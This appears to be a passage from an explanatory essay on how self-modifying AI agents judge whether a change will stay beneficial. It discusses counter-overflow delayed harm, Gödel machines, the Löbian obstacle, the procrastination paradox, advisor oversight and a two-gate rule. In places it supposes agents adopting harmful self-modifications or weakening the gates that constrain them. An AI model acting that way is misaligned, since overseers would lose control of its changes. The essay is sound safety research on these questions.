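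They argue that an optimal reinforcement learning agent can behave in exactly the same way. In the case they analyse, the agent can set its own reward signal to the maximum, and the only other program it could become is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and always receives a reward of 0. Keeping its code is then equivalent to keeping its reward, so the agent avoids delayed harm from self-modification but also never improves.

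### Learning what a changed self is worth

The agent in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* has only finite resources, so it learns from experience what its past actions turned out to be worth. At time t, it looks back at each earlier step i and computes

value(i) = [u(hᵢ) + γu(hᵢ₊₁) + … + γᵗ⁻ⁱu(hₜ)] / (1 − γᵗ⁻ⁱ⁺¹)

The agent adds these values to its history as if it had observed them. It then finds the most probable program that explains this extended history and uses it to predict the value that would follow each possible next action. It plans no further ahead than that action, so it doesn't have to assume anything about what kind of agent it will be later.

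The division in the formula scales the value of a short record up to that of an infinite one, so the formula overvalues modification B in the numerical example (setting aside the paper's requirement that utilities lie between 0 and 1). With γ = 0.9999, it gives B a value of exactly 11,000 throughout the first 10,000 steps after adoption, as if 1.1 per step would continue forever. The correct value is about 6,950. The agent's estimate starts falling towards that value only once the harm has begun, and it is still about 8,040 at 20,000 steps after adoption.

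The agent may learn of a delayed harm sooner if another agent has already adopted the same modification and failed. Because the agent prefers short programs, it favours a single explanation for its own improvements and those it sees in other agents. However, it keeps only the most probable program. If that program models the modification as sound, the agent ignores any small chance of a defect, unless the program itself models defects as random events.

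### Self-AIXI predicts its own actions

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), define an agent called Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. Alongside the mixture ξ of environments, it keeps a mixture ζ of the policies it might be following:

ζ(a | h) = Σ_π ω(π | h) π(a | h)

Here ω(π | h) is the probability that the agent is following policy π, given what it has done so far. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest expected value, assuming that its environment behaves as ξ predicts and that its later actions come from ζ. It doesn't assume that it will act optimally in future, so it could in principle learn that it moves at random after drinking whisky.

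However, the agent learns which policy it is following by watching its own actions, which amounts to another black-box test. Suppose B's failure is that the agent only waits from step 10,001 on. The agent can't tell from its first 10,000 actions whether it is following a policy that fails this way or one that works throughout.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's over time. The proof requires that Self-AIXI's own policy be among those it considers and that it be "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that taking an unusual action doesn't leave the agent much further from optimal behaviour than its usual actions do. They conjecture that this second condition holds except in exotic cases. Wyeth objects that the condition essentially assumes the conclusion, and gives a counterexample. An agent wants to get from one island to another and is an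 excellent swimmer, but it isn't sure that it would choose to swim once it was in the water. It may therefore never jump in and discover that it would have swum. The same distrust could keep an agent from adopting a sound modification. Wyeth offered an alternative theorem for agents that trust themselves, but has since marked it as broken.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) extends self-prediction to agents that form beliefs about whole universes, each of which contains the agent, the way it learns, and everything around it. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge to the truth, even when the future differs from the past. But the guarantee has no deadline, and an agent that relies only on observed rewards and actions must wait for a delayed harm to occur before its beliefs can converge.

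| Agent | Assumption about its later actions | Changes it can predict | Changes it can't predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | They will be the best available | How the world responds to its actions | How it chooses its actions |
| Ring and Orseau's modifiable agent | The new code will choose them | Whatever follows from the code | Gains from faster thinking |
| Self-modeling agent | None | Those resembling changes in its history | Failures unlike any in its history |
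| Self-AIXI | They will follow its learned mixture of policies | Those already visible in its behaviour | Those not yet visible |

### Whether a coarse model is enough

The self-modeling agent needs only a coarse model for some purposes. Its paper gives the example of chess programs, whose playing strength rises fairly regularly with the number of moves they search ahead. This relationship lets one predict how strong an improved program will be before it is built. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) recommends estimating and minimizing the probability of failure as an alternative to proving that an AI system is ethical. A statistical relationship like the one for chess programs might serve as a basis for such estimates.

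But the relationship covers only the effect the model was built to describe. If the deeper search came with a four-digit move counter, the curve would still predict a stronger player. A coarse model can also be badly wrong about risk. Suppose an engineer knew that each of the 787's four main control units had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given flight. If the failures were independent, the chance of losing all four would be one in a trillion. But if the units were switched on together, the chance is close to 1 on the flight that passes the 248-day mark. The calculation is wrong because it omits that the four counters started at the same time.

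Some coarse models do work, because they rule out a whole class of failures. An agent that knows only that a modification stores nothing from one step to the next can conclude that it has no counter or growing library. Such a modification can still fail if its inputs change, but it can't fail just because it has been running for a long time.

Similarly, an agent that knows a restart clears all of a modification's stored state can restart the modification every 5,000 steps, much as the airlines switched off their airplanes. It would keep earning 1.1 per step, minus the reward lost to restarts, without ever finding the counter. It would only need to be right that the restart clears everything. If the modification also wrote its count to a file and read it back, the restarts would not delay the harm.

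### Learning from similar modifications

An agent could also avoid studying the mechanism by relying on experience with other modifications. This works best when an exact copy of the modification has been running for longer elsewhere. If another agent adopted B 10,000 steps earlier and then failed, the first agent can take the failure as a warning without knowing anything about counters, and it needs only a hash to confirm that the two programs are the same. This case is an exception to Miles's remark.

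Meulemans and colleagues give a theoretical reason to extend such evidence to agents that aren't exact copies. Agents can be alike because they share an origin, such as the same base model, or because they independently found the same solution to a task. A universe with similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with unrelated agents, so an agent that prefers short descriptions will expect similar agents to behave similarly.

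However, A and B are also very similar, so 100 successful speed-ups of type A would make B look safe. To avoid this error, the agent has to know which similarities matter, such as the size of a counter, and that requires some understanding of the mechanism. A hash doesn't help because changing a single character in a program changes its hash completely. Miles's agent would treat a harmless correction to a comment as a new modification and run another 1,000-step test.

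The older copy must also have run under the conditions that trigger the failure. A 787 that is switched off for maintenance every few months never reaches 248 days of continuous power. A large fleet of such airplanes could fly for decades without the fault appearing, and each additional year would make the airlines more confident that the airplanes were safe.

### Predicting a more capable successor

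A detailed model might seem impossible when the modification makes the agent more capable. A chess program that could predict every move of a stronger program would already play just as well. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* adds that the environment keeps changing while an agent slowly simulates what it would compute with greater resources.

The agent can often delay adopting a modification, though, even if it can't pause the environment. Suppose the modified agent would do ten times as much computing per step as the present one. With a spare processor as fast as its own, the present agent would need 100,000 steps to simulate 10,000 steps of its successor. During that time it would receive a reward of 1 per step instead of 1.1, so it would lose 10,000 in reward if the modification turned out to be sound. It would also need a good enough simulation of the environment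 and need to know how far ahead to look, since a simulation that stopped after 9,000 steps would show no harm.

An agent can calculate when a counter will overflow without running a simulation or knowing what its successor will do, just as a reader of the 787's software doesn't need to know where the airplane will fly to predict an overflow. Many other program failures can be predicted in the same way. Memory fills up, files grow and numbers exceed their limits regardless of how intelligent the program is.

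The objection is much stronger when the harm comes from the successor's decisions. A better planner might decide to delete old records to save space and then need them 10,000 steps later. To foresee this, the agent would have to follow reasoning that may be beyond it. It can sometimes avoid the problem by restricting what the successor can do. If the records are in storage that the successor can't write to, the agent doesn't have to predict whether the successor would try to delete them. But the agent then has to identify in advance everything that needs protecting, including things that only a more capable planner would think of changing.

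### The detail that the example requires

To predict the failure in the numerical example, the agent needs six facts about the counter: its largest value, its starting value, how fast it rises, what resets it, which instruction reads it, and what that instruction does when the count returns to 0. If nothing resets the counter, the first three give the delay:

D = (number of possible values − starting value) / rise per step

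A four-digit counter that starts at 0 and rises by 1 per step gives D = 10,000. If an earlier trial left it at 3,000, the failure comes after 7,000 steps. The agent needs the last two facts to tell whether the return to 0 does any harm, since many programs contain counters that wrap around without consequences.

An agent with an effective horizon of 10,000 steps should refuse the irreversible modification if D is below about 24,000 and adopt it if D is above that, so it doesn't need to know D exactly. The table shows how the choice depends on the size of the counter, given that staying unmodified has a value of 10,000.

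| Digits in the counter | Delay D | Value of adopting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,050 | Refuse |
| 4 | 10,000 | 6,950 | Refuse |
| 5 | 100,000 | 11,000 | Adopt |

This agent only needs to get the number of digits right. A more patient agent, with a horizon of 100,000 steps, should also refuse the five-digit counter, and would have to consider slower processes that the less patient agent could ignore.

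These six facts are enough to refuse B, because a single fatal counter is reason to reject a modification. To accept a modification such as A, the agent has to establish that there is no such counter anywhere, and nothing else that accumulates and eventually does harm. That means checking everything the modification stores or changes, including files and settings outside its own code. For a short program this may take minutes. If the modification is an update to millions of network weights, there are no declared variables to check, and the agent may have no way to tell which numbers, if any, work like a counter.

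## Proving that a modification stays beneficial

An agent that can read a modification's code can sometimes prove how the modification will behave at every later step, including steps that no test will reach. For a single counter, the proof takes a few lines of arithmetic. Proving that a change leaves the whole agent better off for the rest of its life is much harder. The Gödel machine is the best-known design for an agent that tries to do this.

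### Axioms and proof search

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that runs two programs side by side. One is a problem solver, which can be any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The other searches for a proof that some rewrite of the machine's software would be an improvement. The machine may rewrite any of its software, including the proof searcher, but only after finding such a proof.

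The searcher starts from axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. Besides the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability, they describe

- the hardware: how each instruction changes the contents of memory
- the environment: how the world may respond to the machine's outputs
- the utility: usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life, after the costs of computation
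- the initial state: what is in memory at the start, including the machine's own code.

The last item isn't circular. A program can contain a full description of itself, just as some programs print their own text.

The searcher looks for proofs by running small programs that Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. A technique can add an axiom to the proof, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or delete a line. It can also read part of the machine's memory and add the contents as a theorem. None of these instructions can add an invalid line, so checking a finished proof is trivial.

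Finding the proof can take an extremely long time. The searcher gives each technique a share of its time that shrinks exponentially with the technique's length. If the language has 10 instructions, a technique of 12 instructions gets about a trillionth of the time, so the search may take about a trillion times as long as running that technique alone. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can reuse techniques that worked before, and can replace the searcher once it proves that a faster one is worth installing.

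### The statement the machine must prove

Before installing a rewrite at step t₁, the machine must prove that

u(switch at t₁) > u(do not switch at t₁)

where u is the expected total reward from t₁ to the end of the machine's life. Neither side stops at the end of a test window. Suppose the machine has 20,000 steps to live. In the numerical example, the irreversible modification B yields 11,000 and the old code yields 20,000. The inequality is false, so no proof from true axioms can establish it, even though B earns more at each of the first 10,000 steps. The sound modification A yields 22,000 and could pass. If the machine had only 10,500 steps left, B could pass too, and rightly, because 11,000 is more than 10,500.

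A machine that doesn't switch keeps searching, so the right side includes any better rewrites it would find later. The machine therefore installs a rewrite only if doing so now is better than waiting for an alternative. Schmidhuber calls this global optimality. The left side includes every change the rewritten machine would later make to itself. Schmidhuber answers the objection that a later self-change might be destructive by arguing that the first change must already be provably useful, given all the changes it leads to.

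### The axiom that exposes the counter

A proof about B has to describe how B's counter causes harm. Suppose B saves time by reusing stored results, which stay accurate for 100 steps and are useless after that. It refreshes them whenever the counter is 100 higher than at the last refresh. After the refresh at 9,900, the next is due at a count of 10,000, which the counter never reaches, so from step 10,001 the agent acts on useless results.

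The axiom that exposes this is the hardware axiom for adding 1 to the counter:

- If the count is below 9,999, the next count is one higher.
- If the count is 9,999, the next count is 0.

The first line has the same form as one of Schmidhuber's examples, in which a 64-bit instruction pointer rises by 1 per step as long as it doesn't overflow. Using both lines, the starting count, and the text of B, the searcher can prove that the refreshes stop.

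Without the second line, the searcher can't derive anything about the count after 9,999. It can't prove either that B fails or that B is an improvement, so the machine keeps its old code. It would also reject a sound speed-up whose counter wraps around harmlessly.

A wrong axiom is worse. Suppose the axiom says that the count always rises by 1, as in ordinary arithmetic. The searcher can then prove that B refreshes its results every 100 steps forever, so the machine installs B. Although the proof is valid, the reward still drops to 0 at step 10,001.

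If the searcher reads the counter after 10,000 steps, it adds the theorem that the count is 0, while its axioms imply that the count is 10,000. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the machine could then prove that any rewrite is an improvement. Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these contradictions, because a prediction with a probability below 1 can fail without contradicting them.

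A gap in the axioms is therefore safer than an error, but an omission can also make an axiom false. To reason about the counter, the searcher also needs an axiom listing everything that can write to that part of memory. If the designer forgets one program, that axiom is false.

### What no general procedure can decide

Even with perfect axioms, no procedure can decide for every modification whether it will keep working. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 about properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

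The numerical example shows why no procedure can determine, for every modification, whether it stays beneficial. For any program P, we can build a modification that earns 1.1 per step while running P in the background, one instruction at a time, and that stops working if P ever finishes. A procedure that could determine whether any given modification of this kind works forever could also determine whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

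Single cases can be hard to decide too. Suppose P goes through the even numbers above 2 and finishes at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but nobody has proved or disproved it, so nobody knows whether this modification would ever fail.

Schmidhuber replies that Rice's theorem concerns infinitely many cases, while a real machine faces a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. An agent that runs for a million steps needs to know about at most the first million even numbers, and computers have checked far more than that. But a finite lifetime doesn't always make the question easy, because some programs can't be checked much faster than by running them.

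The theorem also allows a procedure that sometimes gives no answer. The Gödel machine, for example, ignores any rewrite it can't prove useful. An answer is always possible for some restricted classes of program, such as programs with finitely many states and no input, which eventually repeat themselves. But ten four-digit counters together have 10⁴⁰ states, so listing the states soon becomes impossible.

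### An invariant for the repaired speed-up

An invariant makes it unnecessary to list the states. It is a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves, so it stays true forever. Suppose a programmer repairs the speed-up by resetting its counter, c, at every refresh. At each step, the new program does the following:

1. If c is 100, it refreshes the stored results and sets c to 0.
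2. It acts on the stored results and then adds 1 to c.

The invariant is that c lies between 0 and 100 at the beginning of every step. It holds at the start if the program begins with fresh results and c = 0. If c is 100 at the beginning of a step, the program resets it to 0 and then raises it to 1. If c is 99 or less, the program raises it to 100 at most. These two cases cover every step, so the invariant holds however long the agent runs. The counter never overflows because c never comes near 9,999. Since c counts the steps since the last refresh, the agent never acts on results more than 99 steps old.

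The same proof fails for B in exactly one case. The count must rise by 1 at every step for the proof to hold, but in B adding 1 to 9,999 gives 0. We can therefore find the fault from the failed proof, without running the program for 10,000 steps.

The hard part is usually finding the right invariant. The statement that c is never 500 is also true, but it can't serve as the invariant alone, because the program would turn 499 into 500. The proof must first rule out 499, which the stronger statement that c stays at or below 100 does.

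The proof establishes only that the results stay fresh. The claim that fresh results earn 1.1 per step is an assumption about the environment. If the tasks change so that results go out of date after 50 steps, the invariant will still hold, but the reward will fall.

### Trusting a successor that uses the same logic

The repaired speed-up changes only how the agent acts. If the modified agent will keep modifying itself, its value also depends on which later changes it accepts. The present agent can't list all of those changes in advance if its successor is more capable. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) conclude in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that the present agent needs a more general reason to trust its successor.

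Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study a simple agent of this kind. One component suggests an action together with a proof that the action is at least as good as a default. Another component checks the proof, and if the proof is invalid, the agent takes the default. An action may replace the agent with a successor of the same design. To approve such a successor, the agent would like to argue as follows:

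1. The successor will take either its default action or an action that it has proved to be at least as good.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. The successor will therefore do at least as well as its default.

The first line follows from the successor's code. The second is a problem if the successor uses the same logical theory T as the agent, because T must contain the assumption that whatever T proves is true. This assumption implies that T is consistent, since 0 = 1 is false and so T cannot prove it. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory as strong as T can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

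Löb's theorem, from 1955, is more precise. If T proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true" for some statement φ, then T already proves φ. The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ is true":

1. Suppose L is provable. T can then also prove that L is provable, and the two together give φ. So if L is provable, φ is provable.
2. By assumption, φ is true if it is provable. So if L is provable, φ is true.
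3. The conclusion of step 2 is L itself, so T has now proved L.
4. Since L is provable, step 2 gives φ.

By Löb's theorem, if an agent's theory proves that φ is true whenever φ is provable, then the theory also proves φ, whether or not φ is true. Let φ be the statement that a certain action is at least as good as the default. An agent that trusted its own theory in this way for every action could prove that any action, however disastrous, is at least as good as the default. An agent without this trust can't approve a successor that uses the same theory on the grounds that whatever the successor proves is true, even if the successor is obviously good. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes this problem, called the Löbian obstacle. A tiling agent is one that approves the construction of very similar agents, so its design repeats like a tile.

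Fallenstein and Soares argue that a Gödel machine meets the obstacle both when it evaluates a rewrite and when it evaluates staying unmodified. It can't prove that a successor with the same logic is consistent, and it can't prove this about its unmodified self either. An inconsistent machine can prove anything, so if left unmodified it might by luck install the best possible program. Since the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that a rewrite is strictly better than no rewrite. This suggests that the machine may find few proofs that justify a rewrite, but it doesn't refute Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which assumes consistency and covers only rewrites for which the machine has found a proof.

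### Two partial remedies

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss agents whose successors use weaker theories. Let T₀ be ordinary set theory, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆. After seven rewrites, the current agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite in this way.

Benja Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories in which each one proves that statements of a certain form are true if the next theory proves them, so the AI never has to stop rewriting itself. The statements must have the form "for every n, a certain condition holds", where a computer can check the condition for each n. An example of such a condition is "up to step n, the AI does not destroy the world".

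Fallenstein and Soares show that a comparison of discounted rewards can take this form. The agent must prove that, for every n and k,

(reward from the change in the first n steps) + (the most it could earn afterwards) ≥ (default reward in the first k steps)

In the numerical example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9999 and no agent can earn more than 1.1 per step. For small n, B satisfies the inequality because its possible future rewards could still make up for any shortfall. B's total stops growing at about 6,950 after 10,000 steps, while the most it could still earn keeps shrinking. From about n = 12,840, the left side is below 10,000, the value of the unmodified agent, so the inequality fails for large enough k. The agent needs to work out from B's code what B would have earned by then, but it doesn't have to run B for that long.

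### The procrastination paradox

An agent that places too much trust in the theory it reasons with can approve every step of a plan that never achieves its goal. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with an agent that wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. At each step, the agent can press the button, or wait and face the same choice at the next step.

The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that it will press it later. Either way, it will press the button eventually, so it is fine to wait now. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

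The argument fails because each promise to press rests on a later promise, and the chain has no end. A deadline of step 1,000 would end the chain, because the agent would have to press by then. The descending theories also end it, because the last agent has no successor with a weaker theory to pass the task to. An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't prove that waiting is safe, so it presses immediately. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle protects this agent from the paradox, and that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

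The paradox resembles a delayed harm because the agent passes its check at every step and no finite test reveals the problem. An agent that will press the button at step 10,001 has the same record for the first 10,000 steps as one that will never press it.

But B's harm comes after a definite delay, so anyone who watches long enough sees the reward fall. The procrastinating agent never reaches a step at which the harm begins, since it could still press the button at the next one. The causes also differ. The test of B is accurate but too short, while the procrastinating agent relies on an argument that would be unsound even if the agent knew everything about its own code.

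Discounting discourages procrastination but can make delayed harm worse. If the agent values the button press less the later it comes, it presses at once. A commenter on the forum post *Reflective Oracles and the Procrastination Paradox* suggests that discounting probably removes the procrastination problem, but is less sure that it is the right standard, since it implies that a wonderful civilization lasting some finite time is almost as good as one lasting forever. With delayed harm, an agent whose discounting gives it a horizon of 1,000 steps adopts B even if it knows about the failure. In these examples, a designer can still avoid both problems by choosing a discount factor close enough to 1 for the agent to refuse B, since any factor below 1 gives the agent a reason to press at once.

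### Trust without formal proof

Löb's theorem concerns proofs, so an agent that uses probabilities might avoid it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport develop this idea, which they credit to Stuart Armstrong, in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They study updateless agents, which choose actions by the expected utility they would have assigned before making any observations. In the simplest version, the agent chooses its entire policy at once. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

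Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in advance never has to trust a later decision. They also prove a version in which the agent makes each choice separately, but they have to assume that these choices never work against one another. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and try to replace it with weaker ones.

These theorems are of little use for determining whether an improvement will last. In them, the agent can choose any behaviour without using any computing resources, so it would never need a speed-up to earn 1.1 per step. The theorems show when an agent has no reason to abandon a good design, which matters more for keeping safeguards in place than for judging B.

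*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a working note, extends one of the weaker versions to agents that predict their own future choices imperfectly. An error in this prediction carries over to the result without growing, but the note adds that this guarantees tiling only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. Replacing proofs with probabilities also doesn't prevent every problem of self-reference. According to Fallenstein and Soares, an earlier system that did this met the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

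Another response is to keep part of the agent fixed. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a forum post about tiling research, would prefer work that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm, below which the system can still become very powerful. For example, designers could let an agent rewrite how it acts but not its proof checker, and require every rewrite to preserve an invariant. If the designers trust the checker's logic, they can conclude that every version will preserve the invariant, and the agent never has to prove that its logic is sound. However, the agent can't improve its proof checker.

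### How much a proof is worth

The main argument for proof is that it can cover an agent's whole life. Schmidhuber observes that a reinforcement learner could test the lifelong value of only one program by running it, because the test would take its entire life. Soares and Fallenstein argue that even extensive testing isn't enough when a mistake could be catastrophic, and that people also need to understand why the system should work outside the test. They note that engineers already use formal logic where they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software.

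The objection is that agents can prove lasting benefit for few of the changes they would like to make. Soares and Fallenstein expect that engineers could verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but they regard verifying an AI general that runs an entire war as a different problem. An update to millions of network weights has no obvious invariant to prove. Practical systems derived from the Gödel machine test changes on benchmarks instead of proving that they are beneficial.

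A proof is also only as reliable as its model of the world. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which a genetic algorithm had to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, but instead used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. They present this as a warning about testing, but it applies equally to axioms, since a proof based on a model without radio waves would have missed what the circuit was doing.

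A proof that covers only part of the risk can still be useful. If half of all defects lie in the program and a proof from correct axioms rules them out, the chance of a defect falls from 10 to about 5.3 per cent, as it did with the simulator that covered half the causes. If the remaining defects have the same log-uniform delays as before, a clean test of 1,000 steps then lowers the chance to about 2.7 per cent.

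## Deciding whether to adopt a change while doubt remains

An agent that has tested a modification, looked for early signs of harm and read the code will often still be unsure whether the change is sound, but it has to adopt or refuse the change anyway. A simple way to choose is to compare the average results of the two options.

### The average result of adopting

Suppose an agent has 1,000,000 steps left, doesn't discount future rewards and is considering an irreversible modification. A copy of the agent has run the modification for 1,000 steps without a failure. With the log-uniform delays used earlier, this leaves a 1 in 19 chance of a defect.

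If the agent adopts a defective modification, the failure comes between 1,000 and 1,000,000 steps later. The mean delay is

(1,000,000 − 1,000) / ln(1,000,000/1,000) ≈ 145,000 steps

A sound modification gains 0.1 per step, or 100,000 in total. A defective one earns about 159,000 before it fails and 0 afterwards, while the unmodified agent would have earned 1,000,000, so it loses about 841,000. The average gain from adopting is therefore

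18/19 × 100,000 − 1/19 × 841,000 ≈ 50,000

Now suppose that failure means −5 per step instead of 0. A warehouse robot, for example, might keep driving and break parcels. A defective modification then loses about 5,118,000 compared with staying unmodified, and the average becomes

18/19 × 100,000 − 1/19 × 5,118,000 ≈ −175,000

The test result, the chance of a defect and the delay are the same in both cases, but the agent should adopt the change in one and refuse it in the other. Adopting and refusing are equally good when a failure gives a reward of about −1.12 per step. A clean test doesn't show how bad a failure would be, because nothing failed during it.

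The table shows the average gain after clean tests of different lengths, assuming that the agent has a million steps left when it adopts.

| Clean test on a copy | Chance of a defect | Average gain if failure means 0 | Average gain if failure means −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | −2,000 | −466,000 |
| 1,000 steps | 5.3% | 50,000 | −175,000 |
| 10,000 steps | 3.6% | 69,000 | −71,000 |
| 100,000 steps | 1.8% | 88,000 | 32,000 |

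A long enough test makes the modification worth adopting even if a broken robot earns −5 per step, though waiting 100,000 steps gives up about 10,000 in reward if the modification is sound. Making failures less severe can help just as much. If the designers can ensure that a broken robot stops instead of damaging parcels, the average after the 1,000-step test rises by 225,000, even though the modification is no less likely to be defective.

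The chance of a defect can also mislead if considered without its timing. If delays range up to a billion steps instead of a million, the chance of a defect after 1,000 clean steps rises to 6.9 per cent. But half of these defects would appear only after the agent's million steps are over, so the average gain from adopting rises to about 68,000 when failure means 0.

### Asking an advisor

An agent that can't estimate these numbers could leave the decision to someone who can. Kosoy proposes that the agent treat dangerous self-modifications like other traps and delegate to an advisor. At first, the agent would only propose changes, explaining in ordinary language why each one is safe and useful, and the advisor would accept or refuse them. Kosoy expects the explanations to be honest because the agent would choose them from those the advisor might have written.

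The guarantees described earlier require an advisor who never enters a trap and sometimes chooses the best action. They also require that the advisor can step in at any moment and that an action has the same effect whoever takes it. Kosoy calls it unrealistic for an advisor to be constantly ready when the agent acts quickly. This may be less of a problem for self-modification if the agent proposes changes only occasionally.

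Jessica Taylor, another AI alignment researcher, discussed with Kosoy whether an advisor who acts sensibly alone would still do so after taking over one of the agent's plans halfway through. If the agent has begun to build a nuclear reactor and the advisor doesn't understand reactors, the advisor can't tell which next step would be catastrophic. Kosoy proposed that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning. The agent learns from the advisor's behaviour, so it would keep a diary too. An advisor would not build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of how it works, so the agent wouldn't either. Kosoy agreed that one could call this transparency, but argued that it would follow from the learning method without a separate technique. Kosoy has not yet formalised the idea.

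Another objection in that discussion applies to delayed harm. If two advisors disagree about what will happen tomorrow, people can wait and see who is right, but they can't easily test a prediction about the distant future. Kosoy conceded that traps leave some questions that no test can settle, and that the agent must rely on human judgement for those.

An honest explanation may also leave out what matters. For modification B, the agent might explain that the new code saves time by reusing stored results and refreshing them every 100 steps. The agent may believe this, and the advisor would still approve B unless one of them asked what happens when the counter is full.

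An advisor who makes such mistakes can still be useful. After the 1,000-step test, the odds are 18 to 1 that the modification is sound. If failure means −5 per step, adopting it is worthwhile only when the odds are better than about 51 to 1. To reach those odds, an advisor who approves every sound modification would have to catch about 65 per cent of the defective ones, provided that the chance of catching a defect doesn't depend on its delay.

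### The expanding safety envelope

Without an advisor, the agent could in principle list everything that might be true of its modifications, assign probabilities and compute the best plan, including which tests to run first. The calculation above did this for one decision, but it quickly becomes impractical for longer plans. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, if an environment may contain traps, even approximating the best plan is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every problem of this kind in a reasonable time as the problems grow. This is true even for a small number of hypotheses that involve no randomness. Kosoy adds that it is NP-hard even to check whether an agent could learn the truth about a given set of hypotheses without ruinous mistakes.

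Kosoy therefore looks for special cases in which safe learning is possible and a computer can recognize this. One proposal is the expanding safety envelope. Each hypothesis comes with a list of actions that are safe if the hypothesis is true. A safe action costs nothing in the long run, and for every state the list must include an action that is optimal for a sufficiently patient agent. The agent then repeats three steps:

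1. It finds the actions that are safe under every hypothesis it still considers, and chooses among them at random.
2. It observes their effects and discards the hypotheses that predicted something else.
3. It checks whether any more actions are safe under all the remaining hypotheses.

Suppose an agent has found a speed-up that may be A or B. It has also found a code reader, a tool that could identify which one it is, but the reader may be defective and permanently disable any agent that installs it. This gives four hypotheses. Under all of them, the agent can safely keep working and look up what happened to other agents that installed the reader. If the reader turns out to be safe and the speed-up is A, the set of actions the agent can safely take grows.

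| Round | Actions the agent knows to be safe | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep working, look up the reader's record | The reader is safe |
| 2 | Also install the reader | The speed-up is A |
| 3 | Also adopt the speed-up | |

If the record shows that the reader is defective, the envelope stops growing after the first round. The agent then keeps working unmodified and may miss a sound speed-up. Kosoy argues that a computer can check beforehand whether this could happen, and that the time this takes stays manageable as the number of hypotheses grows.

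Running a copy of the modified agent for 1,000 steps would also be safe under all four hypotheses, but the envelope wouldn't grow, because A and B give the same result. In Kosoy's example with two buttons and a deadline, no action is safe under both hypotheses, so the method fails at once.

Many learning algorithms try whatever might turn out well, since even a disappointing result teaches them something. Kosoy points out that this fails badly when there are traps, and suggests being optimistic only about "cheap-to-resolve uncertainty" and pessimistic about the rest. Adopting a speed-up to find out whether it is A or B could do serious harm, but reading the code may answer the question with little effort.

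The proposal is still a sketch, with no proven limit on how much reward such an agent loses. The agent would also miss any harm that none of its hypotheses includes. If it has never considered that a counter might overflow, every hypothesis will list adopting B as safe, and the agent may adopt B in the first round.

### The two-gate rule

Another approach is to limit how far the agent may change, even when a change improves its results. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* proposes a rule of this kind for a learner that classifies examples. The learner accepts a change only if it passes two gates:

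- Its error on a separate set of validation examples falls by at least 2ε + τ.
- It still chooses its predictor from a fixed family with a capacity of at most K.

Capacity here can mean the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. The designer chooses τ, the smallest real improvement worth accepting. The margin ε covers the error of measurement. With high probability, the validation error of every predictor in the family lies within ε of its true error. Leaving out a constant factor,

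ε = √((K + ln(1/δ))/n)

where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the chance that some predictor falls outside the margin. With K = 100, a million examples and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.01.

The rule subtracts ε twice because measurement may overstate the old predictor's error by ε and understate the new one's by ε. If the measured error still falls by 2ε + τ, the true error has fallen by at least τ. The paper's theorem states that, with high probability, this holds for every accepted change and the final predictor is close to the best one in its own class. Because each change removes at least τ of error, the number of changes is limited. For example, if a learner starts with an error of 30 per cent, can reach 10 per cent at best, and requires each change to reduce the error by at least 1 percentage point, it can accept at most 20 changes.

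The capacity gate keeps ε small. The paper illustrates the danger of unlimited capacity with a learner that separates points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. The learner is allowed to raise the polynomial's degree whenever this seems useful, until it can fit any sample perfectly. Capping the capacity of each family separately does not prevent this, because a learner that can move through an unlimited series of single-predictor families, each with a capacity of 0, can still end up with a predictor that fits any sample.

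The agent must also be unable to weaken the gates. The paper suggests making them unchangeable, having someone outside the agent enforce them, or applying the same rule to changes to the gates, but it does not claim to have solved the problem of how to secure whatever protects the gates.

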